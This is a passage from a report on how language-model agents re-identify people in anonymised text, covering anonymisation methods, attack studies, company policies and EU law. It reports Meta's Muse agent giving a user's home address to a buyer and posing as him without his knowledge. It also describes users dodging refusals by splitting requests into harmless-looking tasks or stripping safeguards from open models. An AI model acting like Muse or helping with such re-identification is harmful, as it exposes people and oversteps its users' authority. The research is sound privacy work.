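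Masking programs such as Microsoft's Presidio look for fixed categories, including people, places, organisations and dates, so they leave in details such as a greyhound with a snake bite. An attacker who uses that detail to find the newspaper story can learn the masked hospital and town from it. Paraphrasing hides some of the speaker's style but leaves the newspaper story just as easy to find.

Generalising protects people better because each broader term fits more of them, but it may remove what a reader needs. A study that compares veterinary nurses with vets, for example, can't use "animal care", which covers both. False details keep the passage specific and readable, but they make it untrue and could point to a real person, such as a nurse in Exeter who came from Naples.

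### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

The method in the last row comes from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). An attacking model guesses personal attributes from the text and explains which clues it used. An editing model then removes or generalises those clues, changing as little else as possible. The two steps repeat until the attacking model can no longer guess anything or a set number of rounds is reached.

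In the nurse's passage, the attacker might first point to "Durham" and "Porto". After the editor removes those names, the attacker might still guess Britain from the adder, so the editor would describe the bite only as a rare injury.

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the unedited comments and 66.3% from versions masked by Microsoft's Azure service. After five rounds of the loop, with GPT-4 also doing the editing, it inferred 41.6%. When the editor worked for five rounds without the attacker's explanations, that figure was about ten percentage points higher.

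The loop was best at hiding precise facts. After three rounds, the attacker could name the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Hiding the city while often leaving the country identifiable is a good tradeoff for someone who fears being identified.

In a study with 50 participants, most raters considered the loop's version usable in an online conversation for 93% of samples, compared with 37% for Azure's. Each round cost less than 4 cents per comment.

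Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), in *IncogniText*, changed the goal from hiding an attribute to suggesting a wrong one. The user or the program picks a false value, and the editor adds hints that point to it. If the true location is Durham, the false one might be Cornwall, and the editor might have the nurse mention surfing before a shift. The editing stops when the simulated attacker guesses wrong, which took 1.3 rounds on average.

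On 525 synthetic conversations, Frikha and colleagues' method cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% when they ran the Staab loop. The 7.2% figure may overstate the protection, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, appears to have served as editor, simulated attacker and final attacker. With three other models as editor, accuracy was 13.5–15.4%. A model that judged the rewritten texts gave them lower scores because they contained invented details. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those inventions, which is a fair defence for a Reddit comment but not for an interview that researchers will analyse.

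In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) added a model that checks whether the edited text is still useful. Their system, RUPTA, first edits the text until the right name is no longer among a simulated attacker's top guesses. It then tries to restore useful detail, but only in ways that don't reduce privacy. The publisher has to specify in advance who the person is and what the text is for.

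They tried it on celebrity biographies that had to remain good enough for sorting people by occupation:

| Method | Person still named | Occupation classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 100% | 99.6% |
| Azure masking | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| RUPTA with GPT-4 | 52.7% | 96.0% |

RUPTA protected people no better than the earlier loop but kept more of the information the task needed. About half of the celebrities remained identifiable under either method. Celebrities are hard to protect because models have memorized so much about them.

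### What k-anonymity and differential privacy guarantee

All of these methods are only as good as the attacker they were tested against. Two older ideas offer mathematical guarantees instead.

A table is k-anonymous if every person's record matches at least k − 1 others in all the columns an attacker might use to identify someone. Suppose a file lists the job, region and illness of animal hospital staff, and k is 5. An attacker who is looking for a particular nurse and knows only her job and region finds at least five matching records, so the chance of picking the right one is at most 1 in 5. But if all the matching records list depression, the attacker learns that the nurse has it without knowing which record is hers. The protection also fails if the attacker knows something from a column that the publisher didn't think of as identifying.

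Converting free text into a table would require a separate column for almost every sentence. A column for "has nursed a greyhound with an adder bite" might contain a yes for only one person.

The idea can be adapted by estimating how many people fit a text. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a method called BRANCH, in which a language model picks out facts such as a job or a city, identifies which ones depend on others, and estimates how common each one is. These estimates give an expected number of matches, like the one for the veterinary nurse from Portugal at the start. BRANCH uses only facts that population statistics can plausibly cover, so it would count the nurses and choir singers but could leave out the detail about the greyhound.

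In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) describe a defense against an attacker who has the original documents and searches them for wording from an edited one. A hospital clerk could do this to match a supposedly anonymous record to a patient's file. Lison and Anderson's program finds every phrase of up to eight words, and every combination of up to three phrases, that occurs in fewer than a set number (k) of the originals. A model then rewords those phrases until no such phrases or combinations remain.

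Among 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, about 93% of the eight-word phrases occurred in only one judgment. Telling a model to rewrite the whole text removed only 40–50% of the phrases that could link it to its source. Lison and Anderson's targeted rewriting did much better, but they warn that an attacker who compares meanings can still match the documents. A search for "greyhound that an adder had bitten" won't find "racing dog with a snake bite", but a reader would see that they describe the same event.

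Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its staff use ChatGPT and adds random noise so that ε is 0.5. Any published number is then at most 1.65 times as likely with the nurse's data as without it. An attacker who thought it 50% likely that she was included could become at most 62% confident of it. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however good future models are.

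Differential privacy suits a count because one person barely affects the result, whereas an edited interview depends entirely on the person interviewed. When ε is small, applying the definition to the interview text requires any edited version to be almost as likely as if the speaker had said something completely different, so the edit can preserve almost nothing of what they said.

Researchers therefore use very large budgets. Frikha and colleagues tested a rewriting system called DP-BART with a budget (ε) of 1,000, which gives a formal limit of e^1000, too large to mean anything in practice. The text still lost its meaning. At 2,500 the system changed almost nothing, and the attacker inferred 62.5% of attributes, compared with 71.2% from the originals. Other systems set a budget for each word, but the budgets add up, so 100 words at 10 each also come to 1,000.

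### How researchers test an edited text

Without a guarantee that edited text protects the people in it, researchers can test the text by trying to re-identify them. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) did this with rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court had reason to worry, because over about a decade at least 18 convicted people in Switzerland had asked to change their names after somebody re-identified them.

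The models identified one person in 7,673 rulings, and the researchers concluded that the risk was minimal for now. But most of the models were small, none could search the web, and GPT-4 saw only 50 of the rulings. In a separate test, the team gave GPT-4 seven rulings that they had linked to people by hand, along with access to about 2,000 news articles, half of them unrelated, and it could identify defendants. No single article was enough, because each mentioned different details. Agents with web search can now collect such articles themselves, so the low figure is a poor guide to the risk today.

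A different test asks a model to fill in the blanks. In Charpentier and Lison (2025), *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, a program looks for background documents that might explain each masked detail, and a small model, Qwen3 4B, fills in the masks one at a time. Each answer becomes a clue for the next, but so does each mistake. The researchers therefore ran the attack in several orders and combined the answers. These are the shares of masks in 127 European human rights judgments that it filled exactly right:

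| Attack | With general background | With the original judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single order | 12.1% | 44.7% |
| Several orders combined | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Best single order, with reasoning | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Several orders combined, with reasoning | 15.3% | 57.2% |

The general background included court summaries and synthetic articles about the cases, so an attacker with it knew more than a random stranger. Masking still hid most details from this attacker. It recovered under 7% of the direct identifiers, while an attacker who held the originals recovered 81.5%. The protection therefore depended much more on what the attacker could look up than on the order or the reasoning. A larger model might also do better.

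Both tests can overlook people other than the main subject. The nurse's passage mentions a manager, whom her colleagues could identify once they knew the hospital. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 675 documents that mention 1,712 people. A model tries to infer facts about each person from the edited text, and the score is the share of known facts that the model can't recover.

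One masking program removed 99.7% of the direct identifiers in court judgments but protected 33% of the facts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editor, the Staab loop protected 47% of the facts about the applicant, whom it was told to protect, and 36% of the facts about everyone in the judgment. With GPT-4.1 as editor, the loop also protected 36% of the facts about everyone, while a plain instruction to find and remove personal details protected 67%.

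The ranking reversed on online posts, where the loop protected 87% and the plain instruction 80%. These posts averaged 260 characters instead of 3,900 and mentioned about half as many people. A publisher therefore can't assume that a method tested on Reddit comments will work on court records.

The score counts every fact equally, so revealing that a judge is a man carries the same penalty as revealing a passport number. A document can score 33% without naming anyone.

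### Edited interviews and web search

People are harder to protect from an agent that can look up whatever details an editor leaves in. Wen and Li edited 143 of their synthetic interviews in several ways and had 12 model configurations try to identify the people in them.

The sample included only interviews in which at least one of the 12 had already succeeded. The percentages therefore measure how much editing helps people who are already exposed, but they are weak evidence of how exposed people are in general.

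| Edit | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing of targeted passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Entity masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Targeted redaction | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The averages include some weak attackers, including a small model without search, so the last column better indicates the danger from a capable attacker. Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after entity masking. Kimi K3 achieved the same rate alone, so either no other model found anyone Kimi K3 missed or the combined figure is too low.

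To target their redactions, Wen and Li had a model read the attackers' searches and, where available, their reasoning, and mark the passages that had revealed people's identities. They then trained a small open model to find such passages in new interviews. The small model marked less than 3% of the text, and 77% of what it marked overlapped with the passages it had been trained to find, compared with 20% before training. It learned from many of the same attackers that later tested it, so it may work less well against new ones.

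False details protected people about as well as redaction and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. They often failed when the true version of a detail remained elsewhere in the interview. Several reasoning models also detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate who fitted everything else. Since redaction gives nearly the same protection without making anything up, it is the better choice for interviews that will serve as evidence.

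### Keeping what a study needs

Li and colleagues tried to protect real interviews while keeping them useful for research. They used the 53 Anthropic interviews in which their web agent had found a person or a small group of possible people. Their system, AURA, works in three stages:

1. A web agent attacks the original interview. A model turns the evidence it finds into categories to hide, such as research area or software used, and adds them to the eight attributes from the Staab loop. Another step lists what is worth keeping for research.
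2. The Staab loop rewrites the interview. AURA uses the result mainly to find out which passages changed, and turns those passages into numbered blanks in the original.
3. A model fills the blanks in four different ways. AURA discards versions that are still too specific, then picks the most private of the rest and uses research value to break ties.

Running the attack once at the start takes far fewer resources than running a web search in every round. The blanks also leave most of the speaker's words unchanged, whereas the Staab loop tended to rewrite whole sentences and take them out of the first person.

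To measure usefulness, the team paired facts about each speaker with findings about how that person used AI. A pair such as "health researcher" and "worries about losing skills" counted as kept only if a model could recover both halves from the edited interview. The table gives the number of interviews, out of 53, in which each attacker still found the right person:

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs kept |
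| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, added categories, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, added categories, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
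| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 100 per word | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |

With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA and the Staab loop gave similar protection, but AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs (95% interval 0.1 to 12.7). Filling blanks therefore seems to keep the text more useful, while the added categories provide most of the extra privacy. This makes sense because eight attributes can't cover everything a web search can use.

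Differential privacy did worse than AURA at every privacy budget that left the text readable. At a budget of 10 per word, nobody was identifiable, but the text was no longer readable. One interview began to read like "compassion anderson hz".

When a model rewrote a text only once, detailed instructions left more people identifiable than brief instructions did. The detailed instructions were to make small edits and keep everything else intact, and the model apparently kept too many identifying details. Someone who pastes an interview into a chatbot with detailed instructions could get back a text that looks well edited but is still easy to trace to the person interviewed.

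The success rates are rough because they come from only 53 interviews. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from 5.5% to 25.3%, and zero successes with a rate of up to 6.7%. The comparison also doesn't include unedited interviews, so it can't show how many of the 53 each attacker would have missed without any editing. Repeating some attacks weeks or months later changed at most two results in 17, so chance probably explains little of the difference between methods.

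AURA sometimes changed the facts. Human raters found no false information in 86.9% of the rewritten passages they could agree on. The figure was 81.3% for the Staab loop, 68.8% for the detailed instructions and 50.0% for the brief ones, though raters saw only 16 passages for each of these three methods. A typical error might turn "runs a food business and teaches cooking" into "caterer". Such an error hardly matters in a study of AI use, but a historian or a court could not accept it.

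The Qwen version of AURA kept 97.5% of the findings about AI use but only 75.0% of the facts about the speakers' backgrounds. Researchers who need only the findings could remove much more of the background and lose little, but those comparing professions need the same details that identify people.

### Publishing, sharing or withholding

According to the AURA results, GPT-5.4-mini could still identify about seven people in the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, compared with 40 after ordinary masking. This count includes only people who had already been identified once. Whether it is acceptable to publish the interviews with seven people identifiable depends on how much their answers could harm them.

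Publishers also have only one chance to edit, because they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Li and colleagues recommend testing with several attackers and telling participants about the risk that remains. They also suggest that a person could review the passages AURA marks to catch some of the false information. The open models can run on the publisher's own computers, so the unedited interviews don't have to be sent to an AI company.

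Controlled access avoids releasing a file that can't be recalled. Wen and Li are withholding even their synthetic interviews, because these draw on real people's details. They are designing a hosted service through which other researchers could run tests. The host can block misuse and withdraw access later, but it has to vet users and pay for the service, and outsiders can check the research less freely. If users can read full transcripts, they could still paste one into a chatbot.

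Asking participants for consent again lets the people at risk decide. A publisher could first have an agent try to re-identify people in the edited interviews, then show each participant what it found, which would tell them far more than a general warning. Some participants will have moved or stopped answering e-mails, and their silence shouldn't count as agreement. The nurse also can't consent for her manager, so a text may still need editing to protect the other people in it.

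Withholding the text gives the strongest protection against strangers and makes the most sense when the details that make the text valuable also identify people. A summary or a table of counts, with differential privacy if necessary, may still answer the research question. Either one is a poor substitute for a court ruling, because the public needs the facts and the reasoning to judge the decision. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that barely 1% of German rulings were published in 2021, perhaps partly because courts feared exposing people. They hoped that better tests would lead courts to publish more.

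## Limits set by model developers and platforms

Publishers can edit only the texts they control, and nobody will edit most of what people have already posted online. Companies that build models or run websites can still intervene before training, when someone makes a request, while an agent searches, and where posts are stored.

### Removing people from a model

Developers can leave some personal data out of training. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trains on personal data from third parties and takes steps to minimise the effect on people's privacy. A filter for phone numbers and postal addresses could have caught the contact details that GPT-2 memorised, but it would keep a sentence about Ana Costa's job and choir. Removing every name would leave a model unable to answer many questions about history and the news. Filtering also does little to protect the conference reviewers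 whom Claude Fable 5.2 identified, because much of its information about them probably came from scientific papers that developers want to include.

After training, a developer can try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it stops producing chosen facts. This takes much less computation than retraining the model without the data, but it is hard to tell whether a fact has been removed or the model has only stopped producing it in response to the questions the developer tested. Researchers have sometimes recovered supposedly removed facts by rewording the question or briefly training the model on related text.

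A cruder method is to block a name in the model's output. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A block like this affects everyone who shares the name, and it doesn't stop a model from describing the person.

All three methods act on what a model recalls or repeats. They don't prevent it from reading Ana Costa's name on a web page or inferring Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn.

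### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban building facial recognition databases without consent and classifying people by inferring sensitive attributes. Users who break the rules may lose access, though they can appeal. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and police and intelligence uses need its approval.

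Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* bans tracking people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent" and using agents to build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), a March version of the company's main policy also prohibited violations of privacy law, such as sharing personal information without consent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree different restrictions with some government customers.

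The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a model it released for download in 2025, forbids users from collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about people, including their identity, unless the users have a legal right to do so.

These rules clearly cover a stalker who compiles a dossier. They are less clear about someone who asks which academic wrote an anonymous review, since a name alone may not count as private or sensitive information.

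Usage policies set rules for the customer, while a model specification describes how the model should respond. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a model to refuse to reveal people's private or sensitive details, even those already on the web. This is a "root" rule, which users and developers can't override, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains.

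In OpenAI's examples, a model should give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. It should list estate agents with their contact details, but decline to collect the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's staff. OpenAI treats a flat refusal of the staff request as a mistake, because the model should suggest another way to approach the company.

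There is an exception for material the user supplies. A model may turn an uploaded alumni directory into a table of names and phone numbers, because the user already has that information and reformatting it adds little risk. This reasoning is weaker for a year of pseudonymous posts, because summarising the writer's job, region and hobbies is the first step in matching the account to a person, even though it adds no new facts.

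In every example under the privacy rule, the user knows which person, profession or company they are asking about, so it is unclear what a model should do when asked to name the author of an anonymous text. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to try.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, describes training and tests intended to protect personal data such as a private person's home address. But a model that reliably withholds a named person's address may still identify someone from a description. Wen and Li want developers to test for re-identification explicitly before releasing a model.

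### Why refusals are hard to aim

The search for the peat scientist consisted of summarising an interview, finding papers on a topic and comparing the authors' careers, all of which students and librarians also do. There is little reason for a model to refuse if it is given only one of these steps, and even the full sequence doesn't reveal why the user wants the name.

Journalists trace the source of a leaked video, fraud investigators look for sellers who run several accounts, and publishers test whether an edited interview still identifies someone. People also search for themselves to find out what a stranger could learn. Requests for these purposes can look the same as a stalker's. A user who claims that an account is their own usually can't prove it to a chatbot, and asking about the user's purpose wouldn't help much because a stalker can lie.

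Users can also get around safeguards that depend on a stated purpose. Lermen and colleagues note that Li did this by dividing a search of the Anthropic interviews into harmless-looking tasks. Their own agent identified people in the same interviews without dividing the work this way. They counted the agent's refusals together with its abstentions, so their results don't show how often a refusal protected someone.

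Wen and Li compared open and disguised requests on the same interviews. Openly asking for the person's identity produced 42 of their 43 matches, and a disguised version that never mentioned identifying anyone produced 27. A safeguard that checked only for open requests would have missed all 27.

### Telling a model to protect privacy

A company that builds a product on a language model can add standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. Wen and Li tested an instruction not to identify anyone or do anything that could help re-identify them. They gave it to 12 model configurations, along with the usual request to name the interviewee, using the same 143 synthetic interviews they had used to test editing.

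Mean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of their edits to the text achieved. The average hides very different responses:

| Configuration | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Right name in search results, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
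| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 11.2% | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

GPT-5 Mini usually followed the instruction when it reasoned at length, but usually not otherwise. Llama 4 Maverick correctly named slightly more people with the instruction than without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash did not follow the instruction in 72 of the 143 interviews, and its answer included the right name in all 72.

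Across all configurations, the models withheld a name in 989 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of those cases, the agent had already retrieved the person's name. In one case, it ran eight searches, two of which contained the real name, and received eight pages that named the person, but returned an empty list of candidates.

If the user sees only the empty list, this protects the person fairly well, although the search company has still received their name. It protects them much less if the product displays the agent's searches or the customer can read its logs.

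A model's answer can also reveal too much without naming the person. In 58% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it still described the person in detail, often giving their occupation, institution and research area. One answer gave a researcher's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which would be enough for a web search. A test that counted only correct names would rate Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning as equally safe, although Gemini, which scored zero for accuracy, described the evidence in nearly every case where it withheld the name, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually returned nothing.

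Such an instruction mainly helps with ordinary users of a finished product, who can't change it. Someone who builds their own agent can leave it out.

### Monitoring users and limiting tools

A provider can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. An account that submits 10,000 profiles and asks for a name each time should be easy to notice, and the provider can close it. Someone who looks up a former partner once is much harder to detect, and so is an attacker who spreads requests over several accounts or providers.

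To recognise an attack split into harmless-looking parts, a provider has to connect a user's requests over time. This means keeping and analysing more of everyone's chats, and Pham and colleagues showed that doing so can help a provider link anonymous conversations to known users. Stricter monitoring of attackers therefore reduces other users' privacy. Enforcement could also catch researchers who test the safeguards, because OpenAI's policies ban unsolicited safety testing.

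Restricting web search would protect people a model can't identify from memory, but Wen and Li's results suggest that a mild limit would help little. Kimi K3 averaged about two rounds of searches per interview and Gemini 3.1 Pro about five, and their accuracy was almost the same. A limit low enough to prevent re-identification would also hinder ordinary research.

Filtering the results may be more promising. Wen and Li removed every page from r/IAmA before their agents could read it, and a provider could similarly withhold sites that sell home addresses or search leaked data. This would make a dossier harder to compile while leaving most research unaffected. But it would not hide university staff pages, which are often enough to identify a scientist.

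### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so other people can run the models on their own computers. The developers can't see what users ask the models, close an account or withdraw the models. Users can remove standing instructions and train the models further to weaken their refusals. The restrictions in Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models still apply to private copies as legal terms.

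Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's main test used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Even if every closed model always refused to re-identify people, an attacker could switch to one of these and lose almost no accuracy.

Open models are still subject to some control. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor requests and restrict search. Websites can also limit what an agent reads, whichever model it uses. But a developer can build safeguards into the weights only before release.

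### What websites can limit

Forums and social networks can limit how fast a visitor reads profiles, detect automated copying (scraping) and refuse bulk exports of data. These limits are most useful against database matching. If a forum let each account open 1,000 profiles a day, one account would need 89 days to copy the 89,000 profiles in Lermen and colleagues' largest test. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish within a day unless the forum noticed that the accounts were working together.

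An agent looking for one person may need to read only a dozen pages, no more than a curious human would, so rate limits won't stop it. Hiding a user's posting history from strangers might stop it, since the agent would have fewer clues to combine, but other users would then find it harder to spot spammers and liars.

New limits on a platform also do not protect posts that someone has already copied. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took the Reddit comments for one of their tests from public data dumps. They point out that the only generally effective protection for "anonymized" tables was not to release them, and suggest reconsidering the release of ordinary text too. But online communities consist largely of such text, so they call for rethinking platform policies and social norms rather than for a general withdrawal of posts.

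### When products give private details away

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out everyday tasks for its users. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

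Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. The agent already held Robb's address, so nobody had to re-identify him. Rules against looking up strangers don't address this problem. Asking the user to approve each disclosure of an address would help, though it would make the agent less convenient.

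A second failure came from Muse's sharing feature, and it would have happened even if the model had refused every request to identify a stranger. According to Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026), Meta put the title of each shared chat in its web address. Outsiders could find these addresses through the public records of the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Researchers reached 6,800 shared conversations, some of which contained internal company documents, Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*. Meta suspended sharing in October.

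People who have never used Muse may also be exposed. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add details about their friends, relatives and contacts to the agent's memory. The warning describes a possible risk, not a documented leak, but these non-users are in the same position as the John Smith whose name appeared in someone else's contact list.

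Withdrawing an agent's access to data may not undo the exposure. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. OpenAI's dots agents let users turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

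## How the law treats re-identification

In Europe, legal protection for people who are re-identified depends first on whether a text without names counts as personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identified or identifiable, but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology, all of which language models have changed.

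### Whose effort counts

Patrick Breyer went to court to stop German federal websites from storing their visitors' internet protocol (IP) addresses. The websites couldn't link an address to a name, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the addresses were still personal data for the websites if they had a legal way to get the missing information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The court said a method of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

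A later case shows how little effort it can take to identify someone. In 2020 OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, accused an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud in a press release. It mentioned her sex, her nationality, the size of her grant and her father's job at her university. A German journalist identified and named her. A lower court ruled that an average reader could not have done this, but the Court of Justice of the EU overturned that ruling in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). People in her field could recognise her, and anyone else could identify her by looking through about 70 Greek projects on the funder's website and running a few more searches. She did not have to prove that anyone had identified her.

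At two minutes per project, that search would take less than two and a half hours, so the threshold was low even for somebody working by hand. Wahl (2025) reports in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* that the lower court then awarded her €50,000, partly because most of the identifying details were unnecessary. Greek courts cleared her of all of OLAF's charges.

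European Law Blog (2024) read the OLAF judgment as limiting the "relative approach", under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU still accepted the approach in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), which concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient who can't trace the codes back to people. But the SRB could trace them, so its duty to inform people about who would receive their comments applied whether or not Deloitte could.

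The judges also held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. By that reasoning, an anonymous peer review is information about the reviewer as well as the paper.

The relative approach helps most when a few known recipients get the data. The publisher of a file that anybody can download has to consider anybody with a web agent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, takes roughly this view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released in July. The consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

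The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. This doesn't require a name, so a pseudonymous account is usually personal data even if no one knows who owns it.

The draft also weakens two common defences. One is that nobody would bother to look for an ordinary person, which is how practical obscurity used to work. The EDPB warns against relying on lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. The other is that a contract forbids re-identification. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, so a clause in an AI company's usage policy can't make a file anonymous by itself.

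A publisher can treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something meaningful about a particular person from it. Data that fails one of these tests may still be anonymous, but the publisher must assess more closely whether people can be identified. Almost any interview fails the first test, because no two people give the same interview.

### The same file in 2019 and 2026

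Suppose a company published edited interviews in 2019 and still offers them for download. The search times below are invented, and the cost assumes that investigators charge $72 an hour, as they did in the study by Paleka and colleagues.

| Interview | What a search involves | By hand, 2019 | By agent, 2026 | Personal data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peat scientist | Finding one paper and comparing its authors | 2 hours, $144 | A few dollars | Probably in both years |
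| Veterinary nurse from Portugal | Checking hundreds of clinic pages, choir newsletters and local news stories | 80 hours, $5,760 | A few dollars | Arguably not in 2019, probably in 2026 |
| Office assistant | No public page contains the details | Fails | Fails | Probably in neither year |

The scientist's interview was probably personal data from the start, since the search is about as easy as the one in the OLAF case. Under the EDPB's draft, one such interview brings the whole file under the GDPR unless the publisher handles that interview separately. If the company had left the scientist out, it could have argued in 2019 that the rest was anonymous. By 2026 the nurse's interview, though its text is unchanged, has weakened that argument.

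The EDPB treats anonymous data as personal again once the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, and holds those who process the data responsible. It expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining public information, and recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically. The company would therefore probably need a legal basis to keep offering the download.

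Besides cost, it matters whether whoever makes the inferences can tell which ones are right. In one example in the EDPB's draft, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. The draft doesn't count this as identification. An agent whose confidence ratings show which of its answers are right can therefore turn more text into personal data than an equally accurate agent whose ratings are useless. However, the OLAF case concerned searches by people, so any claim about how a court would treat an agent is still a prediction.

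### Where the European reform stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. This would make it easier to share coded data for research. But a company could also treat forum posts as anonymous and then pass them to somebody whose better search tool could identify the writers.

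The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymised data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had both objected to the Commission's version. Wiewiórowski warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

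The old definition still applies because the European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which it must do before the three institutions can negotiate. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the largest party group has paused Parliament's work.

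Even the Commission's definition would protect companies less as AI agents become more common, because an organisation that can run an agent for a few dollars would struggle to show that it can't identify anyone.

### Whether a model contains personal data

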